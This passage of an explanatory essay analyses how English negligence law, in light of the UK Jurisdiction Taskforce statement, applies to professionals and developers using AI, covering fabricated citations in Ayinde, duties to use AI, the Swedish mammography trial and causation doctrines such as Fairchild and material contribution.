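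The UKJT is firmer about confidential material. Legal Futures quotes its view that a solicitor who puts such material into an insecure system is "highly likely" to breach the duty to the client. Suppose a solicitor asks a free chatbot to improve a letter revealing that her client would pay up to £2m to settle. If the other side finds out, the client may pay £2m for a claim it could have settled for £1.2m. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) report in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that Vos has also warned lawyers that they may lose privilege, the right to keep legal advice from the other side, if they put private data into a public system.

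The last failing is a lack of oversight, such as passing an output to a client without reading it or ignoring a known risk of bias. Hughes-Williams and Brain describe the UKJT's example of a barrister who uses AI to prepare submissions and doesn't remove the authorities it made up. The barrister will have breached the duty of care and may be in contempt of court.

### Ayinde and the duty to the court

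The leading English decision on made-up authorities is the Divisional Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases of actual or suspected AI use. In one, Haringey Law Centre represented a man challenging a Haringey council decision, and his lawyers cited five cases that didn't exist. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) explains that the main issue was whether to start contempt proceedings against the lawyers. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client.

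The court decided against contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that heads of chambers and law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties when using AI. New Law Journal (2025) reports that in future cases the court will ask whether they have done so. At an earlier hearing, the judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) lists that ruling under wasted costs, which a court can order lawyers to pay personally.

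*Ayinde* concerned lawyers' duties to the court. Neither client was suing his lawyers, so the court didn't have to decide whether the lawyers had been negligent towards their clients or what loss the false citations had caused. A client who did sue would have to show, for example, that he lost a claim he would otherwise have had a real chance of winning. The decision would still help such a client, because an expert would find it very difficult to argue that a responsible body of barristers cites cases without checking that they exist.

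### How much can anyone oversee?

A barrister can check a citation in a minute, but many AI outputs are much harder to check. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the UKJT accepted in its draft that investigating and monitoring an AI system is harder than telling professionals to do it, partly because the system's outputs are hard to predict or explain. Mishcon de Reya don't list this point among the main changes in July. The UKJT expected courts to decide in some cases that there is a limit to what a professional can reasonably do, and in others that the professional should not have used AI at all.

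The client has a claim only in the second of these two outcomes, and the UKJT says only that the choice between them will depend on context. A court could sensibly choose by asking what other method was available. Using a system that nobody could check is hard to excuse if the professional could have done the work reliably by hand. But if there was too much work for people to do by hand, imperfect checks may be the best anyone could manage.

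Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the UKJT's example of an auditor who could be negligent for not using AI to look for fraud in a business with too many similar transactions for people to review each one. Suppose there are 3 million transactions and the AI marks 900 as suspicious. The auditor can check all 900, and she might also check a random 300 of the rest for fraud the AI has missed. If she finds nothing wrong in those 300, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unmarked transactions are fraudulent, but 1% is still about 30,000 transactions. A large fraud could therefore get past her even though she has overseen the AI about as well as she reasonably can.

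Medicine has a similar problem. DERM is an AI tool that assesses suspicious skin marks. Mills & Reeve explain that if it finds nothing to worry about, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway with limited human input. A clinician who had to re-examine every such patient would save no time by using DERM. Oversight therefore has to come mainly from testing the tool, tracking its mistakes and sending the kinds of patients it assesses poorly to a person. The UKJT warns that anyone who "fails to exercise oversight" is likely to be negligent. For tools like DERM, this warning makes sense only if oversight includes such measures.

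### What professional bodies require

Guidance from a professional body can make the standard of care more definite. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further than most such bodies with its standard on AI, which has applied to all members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026. The RICS standard covers AI outputs that have a material effect on a surveying service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report.

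*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) requires surveyors who use AI to have a basic understanding of the types of AI system, how they fail, their risk of error and bias, and the risks to data. Firms must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task and review a register of its risks at least every quarter. Before uploading confidential data, they must get written consent from those affected and take reasonable steps to check that the system is safe. According to the document, judges are likely to take RICS standards into account.

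A claimant's lawyer could easily find out whether a firm had written the assessment. But a missing assessment alone wouldn't win the case, because a careful one might have led the firm to use the same system and make the same mistake.

The RICS standard closely resembles the UKJT's list, but it isn't independent support for the list because Matthew Lavy, who led the UKJT's drafting, was in the working group for the RICS standard. The standard also covers how to use AI in much more detail than when a surveyor must use it.

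Lawyers have guidance on AI from the Bar Council and the Law Society. Some time after October 2025, 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* said that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had not yet issued an equivalent, but by August 2026 Hughes-Williams and Brain counted the SRA among the bodies that had addressed the subject. *AI liability in healthcare* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the Law Society's chief executive has called for clearer guidance on how professional standards should adapt. Where guidance is missing or vague, courts will have to rely more on expert witnesses.

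### Negligence for not using AI

The idea that a professional could be liable for not using AI is older than the statement. Hughes-Williams and Brain trace it to a speech Vos gave in March 2024 to barristers who specialise in professional negligence. He described a school of thought that clients will soon refuse to pay people for legal work that a machine can do (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*).

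According to Legal Futures, the UKJT's test is whether a competent person of similar seniority in the same field ought to have used AI for the task. The answer depends on expert evidence and any rules and guidance from professional bodies.

#### The solicitor and the documents

The UKJT's legal example is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who doesn't advise a client to consider AI-assisted review of a large volume of documents. These courts hear large commercial disputes, in which each side may have to search millions of emails for relevant ones. With technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a small set of documents as relevant or not, and a machine-learning system uses those decisions to sort the rest. Lord Justice Birss, quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights*, said this kind of review had been around for at least a decade and that judges had endorsed it.

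The example is fairly safe because the rules of those courts already require parties to consider such software and to explain any decision not to use it, particularly when they have more than 50,000 documents to review. A solicitor who never mentions it has overlooked something the court expects her to discuss.

The loss is also easy to measure. Suppose a client has 1.2 million emails, and lawyers who charge £100 an hour can each read 50 emails in that time. Reading everything costs £2.4m. If £80,000 of software cuts the number they must read to 60,000, the total cost falls to £200,000, so a client who paid for the full review has wasted £2.2m. But because the solicitor's mistake was failing to give advice, the client must also show that it would have followed that advice. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that some clients may prefer to do without AI's benefits to avoid its risks.

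Caroline Hearn of Pinsent Masons expects that many of these disputes will never become negligence claims, because clients will refuse to pay for slow manual review. She also raises a possible claim, which she calls highly speculative, that AI would have found a document that would have changed the result of the case. This would be much harder to win, because the client would have to show both that the software would have found the document and that it would have made a difference.

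#### APIL's objection to the radiologist example

The UKJT's medical example is a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours. In its response to the draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) called this "overly simplistic". It said failing to use cutting-edge technology is unlikely to be negligent, and that a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines and bodies such as the medical royal colleges have recommended it. APIL's caution deserves some weight because a wider duty to use AI would give its members more claims to bring.

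The UKJT kept the radiologist example in its final statement. Browne Jacobson report that the system must also be one that "could have been procured at a reasonable cost", a condition that APIL's account of the draft didn't mention. Clyde & Co add that the radiologist may face criticism especially if the decision not to use the system doesn't withstand logical analysis, which is the *Bolitho* test. But the UKJT didn't adopt APIL's list of preconditions. Its reference to guidance "if any" implies that using a tool could become the required standard without any guidelines.

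The UKJT is right about the law. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), solicitors in Hong Kong paid a client's money in return for a promise from the seller's solicitor, who disappeared with the money. Almost every solicitor there followed the same practice, but the Privy Council held the client's solicitors negligent because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. Hearn similarly warns that even a widespread market practice may not protect professionals. But APIL's prediction is better for a new medical tool. Without large studies or guidelines, a hospital will easily find respectable radiologists who chose to wait before using the tool, and a judge will rarely call them illogical.

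A&O Shearman similarly object that professionals should be left to choose between suitable tools. They suggest that the radiologist could be liable because the tool might have made a major difference to the outcome, and note that the UKJT's other examples involve smaller differences. Professionals already have much of this freedom under *Bolam*, since their choice is negligent only if no responsible body of the profession would support it or if that support is illogical.

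A patient might try to avoid the *Bolam* test by arguing that her doctors should have told her about the AI. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives, and can't rely on professional practice to justify withholding a material risk. But the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the *Bolam* test still applies to which alternatives are reasonable, so this argument probably wouldn't help her until responsible radiologists considered AI reading a reasonable alternative.

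### Testing the example on the Swedish trial

Breast screening has some of the best evidence on whether AI finds cancers that radiologists miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for cancers.

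The table gives the main results. The number of cancers found at screening comes from an earlier report of the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening or within two years of the last, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
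| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An expert witness could point out that the trial was large and randomised, and took place in a real screening programme. Screening found a higher share of cancers in the AI group, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to explain (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not increase. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. A hospital that adopted the system could therefore easily defend that decision under *Bolam*. The expert could also say that a screening service should now have a reason for not considering the system. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the trial confirms a role for AI in the future of screening.

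But the trial doesn't show that a radiologist who reads mammograms without AI is negligent. It compared two ways of organising a screening service, and an individual radiologist normally can't buy the software or decide how many colleagues read each image. The UKJT's condition about reasonable cost therefore fits a claim against the hospital trust better than a claim against the radiologist. Mills & Reeve describe AI for reading mammograms as still in trials in the UK, so a radiologist who works without it is following normal practice. The Swedish figures on later cancers, and on the share of cancers that screening found, also can't be used against anyone who read a mammogram in 2024, because Gommers and colleagues published them only in January 2026, although early results on detection had appeared in 2023.

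The trial tested one AI system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined it with two other studies and found 13% more cancers with AI, but the true effect could have been anywhere from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using the combined figure because the studies addressed different questions. None of this evidence shows how well a different AI would find lung tumours on a chest scan.

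An expert could also misuse the two headline percentages. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, and the European panel noted that most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the woman most likely to sue is one whose cancer appeared soon after a clear result. Such cancers were only 12% less common with AI, with a margin of error from 35% less common to 18% more common.

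On those figures alone, she couldn't show that AI would probably have found her cancer. She might do better with her own mammogram, because the hospital should still have it and an expert could run the AI on it. The expert would need the version available at the time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the kind she would be suing over, the figure was about 45% for both versions.

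## Proving that the AI caused the loss

The woman whose cancer appeared soon after a clear mammogram has to satisfy the but-for test even if she shows that the hospital should have used AI. Stewarts' *Causation* (2021) illustrates the test with the 1960s case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. A casualty department carelessly sent home a man with stomach pains and sickness, and he died of arsenic poisoning the same day. His widow's claim failed because he would have died even if the hospital had treated him promptly.

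The Supreme Court applied the same test in *Davies v Bridgend* (2024), which LawTeacher's *Case Summaries* describes. Japanese knotweed had spread from council land to a neighbouring property and reduced its value. The homeowner recovered nothing because the property had lost that value before the council's breach began in 2013.

The claimant has to prove that the breach caused the loss, not just that the AI did. Fetto and Bershadski (2022), in *Causal uncertainty in PI claims*, list six questions from the Supreme Court's decision in *Meadows v Khan*, and the one on factual causation is whether the loss is the consequence of a breach. Even if an AI forklift clearly broke someone's leg, the claim fails if the accident would have happened however careful the company had been.

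### When opacity doesn't matter

Suppose a solicitor asks an AI tool to summarise a client's office lease. The summary gives 30 June as the client's deadline for giving notice to leave, but the deadline in the lease is 31 March. The solicitor passes on the wrong date without opening the lease, and the client has to pay five more years' rent. The client does not need to show why the tool got the date wrong, because the breach was the solicitor's failure to read the lease, and anyone who read it would have seen the right date.

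Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the UKJT expects that in many cases neither autonomy nor any other feature of AI will be causally relevant.

Opacity matters when the carelessness affected how the system itself works. If the software firm trained its scan-reading tool on too few small tumours, a judge has to decide whether a properly trained tool would have marked the 9 mm tumour, even though no such tool exists. Clyde & Co see a similar problem for patients whose doctors misused AI, because it may be hard to reproduce the result of proper use.

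The UKJT distinguishes evidential from scientific uncertainty. Mandagere explains that evidential uncertainty arises when someone destroyed, tampered with or never gathered the relevant material. For example, the trust may not have recorded which version of the tool read the scan. The uncertainty is scientific if the trust kept everything, including a full copy of the model, but no expert can explain why the tool missed the tumour.

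### Missing records

Robolawyer warns that smaller AI providers may not log interactions or document how they configured a system. The UKJT's answer is a 2010 Court of Appeal decision, *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*. Mr Keefe had worked on the company's ships, and the claim was that noise on board had damaged his hearing. The company had never measured the noise, although it had a duty to, so nobody could prove how loud it had been. The claim succeeded, and the court held that a judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically when the defendant's breach of duty has made proof difficult.

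According to Mandagere, the UKJT thinks a court might do the same for AI if an application developer failed to make sure its system recorded certain inputs, or if a professional failed to write down why an output seemed reliable. According to Robolawyer, the draft also said that courts may make presumptions against a defendant who should have kept a record and didn't.

This argument works only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record. The shipping company clearly had to measure noise, because the measurements were meant to protect its workers. English law has no general duty to log what an AI system does, so a claimant would first have to persuade the judge that a reasonable developer or user would have kept the log. This should get easier as good practice becomes established. Clyde & Co already recommend that clinicians who consult chatbots document why they used the tool, what they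 asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

A benevolent reading helps a claimant whose evidence falls just short. Suppose a nurse remembers seeing an error message on the tool, and the trust kept no log although it should have. A judge who would otherwise have put the chance of a faulty setting at 45% might accept the nurse's account and find for the patient. The approach doesn't help if nobody remembers anything and a faulty setting is merely possible, because there is then no evidence to read benevolently. *Keefe* applies only against the defendant who should have kept the record, so the trust's missing log wouldn't count against the software firm.

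### Rerunning the system

Missing records matter less if an expert can recreate what happened. Mandagere quotes the UKJT's view that parties can sometimes fill gaps in the records with "expert evidence obtained through experimentation". A&O Shearman mention simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a father to give his daughter ten times the right dose of a medicine, and she suffers liver damage. The developer had carelessly left out an instruction to check every dose against a reference list. An expert asks the same version of the chatbot the father's question 1,000 times without the instruction and 1,000 times with it. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 200 times without the instruction and 80 times with it.

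So the safeguard prevents 120 of every 200 dangerous answers, or 60%. If nothing distinguishes the father's conversation from the others, there is a 60% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the answer he got, so the daughter proves causation.

More generally, the failure rate without the safeguard must be more than double the rate with it. St John's Chambers' *Breach of duty and causation* (2018) describes a similar "doubling" of risk as perhaps the test for some injuries, but notes that this is controversial. The table shows what different results would prove.

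| Dangerous answers per 1,000 without the safeguard | Dangerous answers per 1,000 with it | Share the safeguard prevents | Causation proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 90% | Yes |
| 200 | 80 | 60% | Yes |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | No, but only just |
| 200 | 150 | 25% | No |
| 900 | 500 | 44% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | Not yet, because there are too few failures |

With 900 and 500, the daughter loses even though leaving out the safeguard added 400 dangerous answers per 1,000, more than in any other row. She loses because most of the 900 would have happened anyway. Her lawyers should instead allege that releasing the chatbot was the breach. No careful developer would release a chatbot that gives a dangerous dose half the time even with the safeguard, and the father would never have received the answer if the developer hadn't released it.

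In the last row, chance could easily explain the difference. If the safeguard did nothing, the version without it would still produce at least four of the five failures about 19% of the time. The expert could reduce this uncertainty by running the test 100,000 times. AI is easier to investigate than medicine in this respect, because nobody can rerun a patient's illness to compare outcomes.

Where the figures are 200 and 150, the daughter might argue more simply that a new run with the safeguard gives a safe answer 85% of the time, so she would probably have been fine. But a new run without the safeguard is safe 80% of the time, so the argument would work even if the safeguard did nothing. Stewarts cite an American case, *Central of Georgia Railway v Price* (1898), to show that but-for causation isn't always enough. A railway carelessly carried a passenger past her station, and a lamp exploded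 in the hotel where she had to spend the night. She wouldn't have been in the hotel without the railway's mistake, but the mistake hadn't made the lamp more dangerous, and she lost her case.

An experiment is useful only if it closely matches the original event. The expert needs the same version of the model, the same settings and hidden instructions, and the full earlier conversation. Developers often change or withdraw models, and if the developer has deleted the version involved, the expert may have nothing to test.

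The difficulty also depends on what the defendant did wrong. If the defendant failed to add a separate filter that checks the model's finished answers, and the father kept the conversation, the expert can run the filter on the actual answer and needs no statistics. If the mistake was in the training data, the expert may have to train a second model on better data. That might be affordable for a small scan-reading tool, but for a large foundation model it would cost far more than almost any claim is worth.

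### Fairchild and the risk of harm

The UKJT points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) for cases where no experiment can show what caused the loss. Several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. Under the but-for test, each employer could have blamed the others, and all of them would have escaped liability. The House of Lords held that a worker needed to show only that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease.

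The UKJT also suggests that the opacity of AI "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way", in a passage Mandagere quotes. It doesn't predict that a court will do so, and judges have confined *Fairchild* carefully. New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008) sets out five conditions for applying it from *Hull v Sanderson*, a case about a turkey plucker who caught a stomach infection. The current state of science must make it inherently impossible to prove exactly how the injury happened. The defendant's conduct must have materially increased the risk and been capable of causing the injury. The injury must have come from the kind of risk the defendant created, and from the same agency (such as asbestos dust) that was involved in the wrongdoing.

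Two of these conditions would be hard for most people harmed by AI to meet. The impossibility of proving causation has to come from the limits of science, so it isn't enough that the developer deleted its records or that an experiment would be too expensive. As experts get better at rerunning AI systems, fewer cases will qualify.

The other obstacle is the requirement of a single agency. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went blind after doctors carelessly gave him too much oxygen. The oxygen could have caused the blindness, but so could several other conditions common in premature babies. The House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen was to blame, and *Fairchild* did not overturn that decision. A missed tumour is usually more like *Wilsher*, because poor training data, a shrunken image and the wrong type of scanner are different possible causes rather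 than repeated exposures to the same one.

An AI case would easily fall within *Fairchild* if three factories each relied on a badly chosen AI ventilation system and exposed the same worker to asbestos, but the difficulty of proving causation would have nothing to do with the AI.

#### What an extension would change

Suppose the daughter's damages in the chatbot example would be £400,000. On the figures of 200 and 150, there is only a 25% chance that the missing safeguard made the difference, so she gets nothing under the ordinary rule. If a court extended *Fairchild*, she could succeed by showing that the developer had raised the risk from 15% to 20%.

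But she might not receive the whole £400,000. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that a defendant liable under *Fairchild* should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that decision within months, but only for mesothelioma. If a court followed *Barker*, the developer would pay a quarter of the damages, or £100,000.

A judge who took this step would have to explain why the daughter should recover when a patient with only a 25% chance of having been injured by a surgeon's negligence doesn't. The AI's opacity isn't much of a reason, since many medical injuries can't be fully explained either. The workers in *Fairchild* also had a stronger moral claim, because careless employers were responsible for the asbestos, whereas a carefully built chatbot would still have given three-quarters of the dangerous answers.

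That last difference might not prevent a court from applying *Fairchild*. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court applied it although the only other source of asbestos was the general atmosphere and the employer had raised the risk by only 18%. But the disease was again mesothelioma. In litigation over Covid-19 in care homes, reported in CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, the claimants also relied on *Fairchild*, but the court held that it didn't apply.

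Courts would have to extend *Fairchild* further to cover claims for financial loss. A&O Shearman report that no court has applied it outside personal injury, although the UKJT notes that some people argue against this restriction. *Fairchild* is therefore good evidence that judges can change the rules on causation, but weak evidence that they will do so for AI.

### Material contribution to damage

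The final statement adds a separate principle for harm with several causes. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant can then succeed against one of them by showing that its breach materially contributed to the damage. The UKJT says there is "no reason in principle" why courts can't use this approach for harms caused by AI (paragraph 107, quoted by Clyde & Co).

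Under *Fairchild*, the claimant needs to show only that the defendant contributed to the risk of harm, but here she has to show that the defendant's carelessness contributed to the harm itself.

Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the Supreme Court recently endorsed the principle more generally, but neither names the decision. They most likely mean *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), about insurance claims by businesses that closed during the pandemic. Insurers argued that the Covid-19 cases near any one business had made no difference, because the Government would have imposed the lockdown anyway. The court rejected this, giving the example of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient to make the bus fall, but it would be absurd to say that none of them caused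 it.

If the decision is *Arch*, it supports the logic of the principle better than it supports applying the principle in negligence, because the court was deciding what insurance policies covered rather than when a careless person has to compensate a stranger.

#### The two waste plants

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by human employees and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. Together, the discharges take the pollution above a threshold.

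On that description, the example doesn't illustrate the principle. The table assumes that the harm occurs only if pollution goes above 70 units and that the river was clean to begin with.

| Discharges | Total | Level without one of the plants | Level from one plant alone | What each discharge is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 40 units | 80 | 40 | 40 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Two of 80 units | 160 | 80 | 80 | Sufficient but not necessary |
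| Three of 40 units | 120 | 80 | 40 | Neither necessary nor sufficient |

When two plants discharge 40 units each, the ordinary but-for test is enough to make both liable. If either had taken care, the level would have been 40 and nobody would have suffered harm.

If the two plants discharge 80 units each, the but-for test fails, because either discharge would have been enough to cause the damage without the other. Mills & Reeve's description of the principle, under which the harm would have occurred in any event, covers this case, but Mishcon de Reya's doesn't.

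When two equal discharges together push pollution over the limit, each must be either necessary or sufficient for the harm. Removing one plant's discharge leaves the level that the other produces alone. Each discharge is sufficient if that level is above the limit, and necessary if it isn't. Existing pollution in the river doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to the level in both tests. With three plants, a discharge can be neither necessary nor sufficient. If each plant discharges 40 units and it takes two discharges to exceed the limit, no plant could have caused the harm alone, and no plant could have prevented it by taking care.

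The AI makes no difference in any of these versions, because the example assumes that the plant using it was negligent. A claimant would first have to prove that negligence.

#### Three faults in one tool

The principle could be more useful when several companies contribute to one AI system. Suppose the scan-reading tool gives each suspicious area a score out of 100 and marks anything that reaches 40. If every company in the supply chain had worked carefully, the 9 mm tumour would have scored 90. But the data provider's wrong labels, the foundation model's shrinking of the image and the software firm's poor adjustment each took off 30 points, so the tumour scored 0.

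The tool would have scored the tumour at 60 and marked it if it had only one of these faults, but any two would have lowered the score to 30 and made the tool miss it. Each company can therefore correctly argue that its own care would have made no difference, and on a strict but-for test the patient loses against all three. Material contribution would prevent this if each company owed her a duty and was careless.

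She would still need evidence for the numbers. The effects of faults in a neural network rarely add up so simply, and an expert would have to test the tool with each fault removed in turn. If the tests showed only that a fault made missed tumours more common in general, she would have proved that it contributed to the risk but not to the damage. The care-home claimants had this problem. CMS report that the claimants couldn't link the infections to virus particles for which the defendants were to blame, and that the judge refused to let them use material contribution to get round the limits on *Fairchild*.

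#### How far the principle reaches

Mandagere says that the principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers, but the older case law is wider. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker developed lung disease from silica dust in his employer's workshop. The employer's breach caused some of the dust, and the rest was nobody's fault. The employer was liable because the dust from the breach had materially contributed to the disease. On that basis, a patient could perhaps rely on the principle where one careless fault combined with limitations that even a good tool would have to cause the harm.

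Courts have also disagreed about which injuries material contribution applies to. A divisible injury gets worse with each dose, as hearing loss does with noise, while an indivisible one either happens or doesn't. In 2018 St John's Chambers associated material contribution with divisible injuries, but in *Holmes v Poeton Solvents* (2023) the Court of Appeal held that it applies to both kinds. The claimant still lost, because the causes of Parkinson's disease were too uncertain for him to prove that a solvent at work had contributed to his.

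The most recent authority, *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira*, is more cautious. The claim concerned psychiatric care before a suicide, and the Court of Appeal kept the principle within narrow limits and said it was no substitute for the but-for test (LexisNexis, 2025). That could matter to families who blame a chatbot for a suicide, because suicides usually have many other possible causes.

Holt (2026), in *Material contribution*, considers extending the principle to climate change claims against polluters, but accepts that the present tests for causation don't naturally fit such harm. A claim against one of 10,000 websites whose errors entered a model's training data would raise the same difficulty, since a contribution has to be more than trivial to count.

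### The cost of proof

APIL's main objection was that claimants may struggle to get the evidence. In its response to the draft, it pointed out that someone whose fridge catches fire after a software update has the fridge but probably not the software that runs it. It said these difficulties would be particularly severe before a claim starts, when the claimant has to decide whether there is a case. It also worried about harm without obvious human fault, such as harm from biased training data, and about vulnerable people having to bring such complex claims.

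The draft said that courts "may well" approach causation differently where evidence is lacking, but it "remains to be seen" whether they will need to do so for AI. This uncertainty prompted APIL's warning about law firms avoiding these cases.

The economics of personal injury work support APIL. Most injured people can't pay a lawyer by the hour, so firms act on a no-win, no-fee basis. Suppose it would cost a firm £120,000 in staff time and experts to prove that a careless developer caused an injury. If the firm wins, the developer pays those costs, and the firm can also take a success fee from the client, which the law caps at 25% of the damages for the injury itself and for past losses. If those damages come to £80,000, the firm can gain at most £20,000, but it loses £120,000 if it can't prove causation. It would have to win six such cases for every one it lost to break even.

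Claimants can reduce the problem in some ways. A court can order a likely defendant to hand over documents before a claim begins. Enyo Law's list of what to look for includes audit logs, testing documents and model cards (short descriptions of what a model is for and how it performs). If the same fault injured 300 people, they could share the cost of one experiment. APIL asked the UKJT to explain how AI claims would fit the existing rules on group litigation.

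Lavy, the lead drafter, acknowledged at the launch that consultees had asked about proving causation. He told the Law Gazette that "absolute certainty might await the outcome of cases". But he thought the gap was more theoretical than real, because courts had found ways to deal with difficult cases such as mesothelioma. According to Mishcon de Reya, the draft had similarly described the challenges as "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields.

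This is reasonable as a statement of legal doctrine. An AI system is in some ways easier to test than a human body, and *Keefe* gives judges a sensible way to deal with defendants who should have kept records. But the mesothelioma cases are a less reassuring precedent than Lavy suggests. The workers needed the House of Lords to change the law in 2002 and Parliament to legislate four years later, even though they were a large group with the same disease and a well-understood cause. A father with one bad answer from a chatbot has none of those advantages. The experiment that could prove his daughter's case might take a developer an afternoon, but he can't run it unless the developer still has the version of the model that gave the answer and a court makes the developer cooperate.

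## Misuse, autonomous behaviour and the victim's own fault

Even if the developer cooperates and the experiment shows that the missing safeguard probably led to the dangerous answer, the developer could escape liability if a later event broke the "chain of causation", the link between the breach and the loss. Suppose a pharmacist phoned the father that evening and told him the right dose, but he gave his daughter the larger one anyway. The but-for test would still be met, because the father would never have considered that dose without the chatbot. But a judge would probably hold that his decision, made after a clear warning, broke the chain.

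This part of the law, legal causation, concerns whether a defendant should be liable for a loss that its breach helped to cause. Judges have no single formula for it. A later event is more likely to break the chain of causation if nobody could have foreseen it, or if someone freely chose to do harm. It is much less likely to do so if the defendant had a duty to guard against that event. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked. A thief stole some jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

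With AI, the later event may be a criminal's misuse of the system, the system's own behaviour or the victim's carelessness.

### Misuse by someone else

English law doesn't usually make one person pay for harm another person chose to do. The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police officers attended an accident on an icy road, put up a sign telling drivers to slow down, then removed it and left. Within half an hour another car slid on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's, killing both drivers. His widow's claim failed because the officers had left the road no more dangerous than if they had never come. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows relied on the distinction in *Robinson* between causing harm and failing to prevent it.

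The main exception for AI developers is creating a source of danger. Horwich Farrelly's *Insight 192* (2022) states that A may be liable to C if A created, or was responsible for, a danger that B then exploited. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff gave the example of someone who buys the fireworks for a village display and keeps them in an unlocked shed. Some boys get in, set them off and burn down the house next door. He thought that the person who stored the fireworks might well be liable.

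A&O Shearman report that the UKJT thinks it "not impossible" for a developer to fall within this exception. The developer would have to release a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could use it to cause certain kinds of harm. The UKJT adds that "such cases are likely to be rare".

#### The ship in Bangladesh

The courts recently considered a borderline case of this exception. In 2018 Khalil Mollah fell to his death while taking apart an oil tanker at a shipyard in Bangladesh. Such yards had no scaffolding or harnesses. Maran, an English shipbroker, had arranged the tanker's sale to a dealer the year before for over $16m. Mollah's widow sued Maran, arguing that it must have known where the ship would end up because the price was high and little fuel was left on board.

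In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim. Deka Chambers' *Special Briefing* (2021) explains that the High Court judge had treated the sale as an act by Maran, rather than a failure to protect the workers. This made it arguable that Maran was responsible for the danger, although the shipyard was the immediate cause of the death.

A&O Shearman fairly cite the case as a sign that English courts will entertain claims that push the boundaries of the law here, but the court decided only that the claim wasn't bound to fail. Norton Rose Fulbright note that the court called the argument "an unusual extension" of earlier cases. According to Heppinstall's *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard* (2021), the case then went back to the High Court on a point about time limits, and the claim might well have been brought too late.

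The facts of *Begum* were also more extreme than most AI misuse. The court assumed that Maran knew the ship was going to Bangladesh, where, on the evidence, working practices inevitably caused shockingly high rates of death and serious injury. A company that offers a language model to 100 million people knows that some will misuse it, but not which ones or how. *Begum* would be more useful against a developer that licenses a face-recognition model to a customer it knows is building an app for stalkers.

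#### The knife maker

The UKJT compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that a few people will use its knives to stab someone, but it isn't liable when they do. Freshfields explain that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation.

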